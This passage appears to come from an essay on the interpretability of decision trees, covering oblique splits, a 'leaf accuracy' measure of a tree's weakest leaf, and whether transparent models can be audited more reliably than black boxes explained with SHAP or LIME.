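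Researchers who build oblique trees, which split on weighted sums of features, disagree about how readable they are. Laack describes them as "still being fairly interpretable", citing the 1994 paper on OC1, while Marton warns that a split on many features is harder to interpret. In the 2011 experiment, readers did better with decision tables than with oblique rules, but they also did better with tables than with ordinary trees, so the result doesn't show how much harder the weighted sums made the task. A direct test would give people an oblique tree and an axis-aligned tree of equal accuracy and ask them the same questions about both.

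### A weak leaf in an accurate tree

People can read a tree correctly and still trust it too much. Suppose a tree is tested on 1,000 cases. It is right for 855 (95%) of the 900 cases that fall in all but one of its leaves, but for only 57 of the 100 in the last leaf. Its overall accuracy is (855 + 57)/1,000, or 91.2%. Someone whose case falls in the weak leaf sees a rule that looks as reliable as the others, although it is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

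Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, measure this problem with leaf accuracy, which is the accuracy of a tree's worst leaf:

leaf accuracy = the smallest value, over all leaves, of (correct predictions in the leaf / cases in the leaf)

Researchers compared two trees of similar overall accuracy on a data set called pol, which has two equally common classes. In the CART tree, the weakest leaf was right for 57.1% of the test cases that reached it. In the tree from their own program, which maximises the accuracy of the weakest leaf on the training data, the figure was 86.5%.

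Across the classification data sets from Grinsztajn and colleagues' benchmark, the program raised leaf accuracy by an average of 7.1 points over CART, with both limited to depth four and at least 50 training cases per leaf. It took up to eight hours on eight processor cores for each tree. It can also lower overall accuracy. On the COMPAS data, its tree was right less than 65% of the time, compared with about 67% for CART.

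Higher leaf accuracy doesn't always mean better predictions. Suppose two neighbouring leaves both predict "deny", and one is right for 57 of 100 cases and the other for 285 of 300. Merging them gives one leaf that is right for 342 of 400, or 85.5%. The lowest leaf accuracy rises by 28.5 points, but every applicant gets the same prediction as before, and the tree no longer shows which group's predictions are uncertain. Nemecek and colleagues merge neighbouring leaves that predict the same class, and note that this often raises leaf accuracy.

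Chance also affects the measure, because the measure is based on the worst of several results. If a tree had 16 leaves that were each truly right 80% of the time, and each was tested on 50 cases, the worst leaf would typically appear to be right only about 70% of the time.

In noisy problems, some leaves will predict poorly whatever the program does. One leaf in the group's own COMPAS tree predicts a new offence for people under 23 with up to three prior counts, and it was right for 60% of the test cases. A tree could print that percentage in the leaf, along with the number of cases behind it. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) reports a small evaluation of a tool for exploring forests, in which two experts found trees familiar and easier to follow than the tool's other views. Showing the class counts in each leaf didn't seem to make the trees harder to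 read.

Printing the number of cases in each leaf may not be enough. Kliegr collected nearly 3,000 judgments in experiments on how people interpret rules learned from data, and found evidence that people pay too little attention to sample size. A reader may therefore trust a leaf with five cases as much as one with 500. A warning on small leaves might work better than a number.

### Checking a model and checking its explanation

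The main reply to Bell and colleagues is that people can check a transparent model exactly, a benefit their tasks didn't measure. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank ever approves someone with an existing loan can read one branch of the loan tree and answer for every possible applicant. If the bank used a forest instead, SHAP charts for 1,000 applicants would not rule out an exception among other applicants.

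Rudin objects that explanations added to a black box may misstate what it does. Garouani and colleagues also warn that people may be able to manipulate explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. In a law-review article, Babic and Cohen (2023) call explanations of a black box "fool's gold". They argue that it is better to use an interpretable model, and openly accept that it may be less accurate, than to rely on such explanations.

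In a second experiment, Nemecek and colleagues added boosted trees to each leaf of their small tree, which brought overall accuracy to within about one point of ordinary boosted trees. But the small tree's predictions matched those of the added models in only 62.3% of cases on average, so in the rest the readable diagram no longer explained the decision.

Bell and colleagues didn't test what happens when an explanation is misleading. The feature that stood out in the SHAP chart was almost always the most important one for the whole model, so the chart usually led participants to the right answer. Participants also didn't have to find a mistake in a model or show that it never used a certain feature. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that nothing was at stake for the participants and that such tasks may not reflect real decisions. They don't recommend black boxes in general.

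In Piltaver and colleagues' third task, the closest these experiments come to an audit, people checked a statement against a tree and were right 96% of the time. This shows that people with some training can check small trees quickly and reliably. The task had no black box for comparison, so it doesn't show how much worse they would have done with a forest and SHAP charts. Researchers could find out by planting the same fault in both kinds of model, such as a rule that refuses everyone over 60, and counting how many people notice it.
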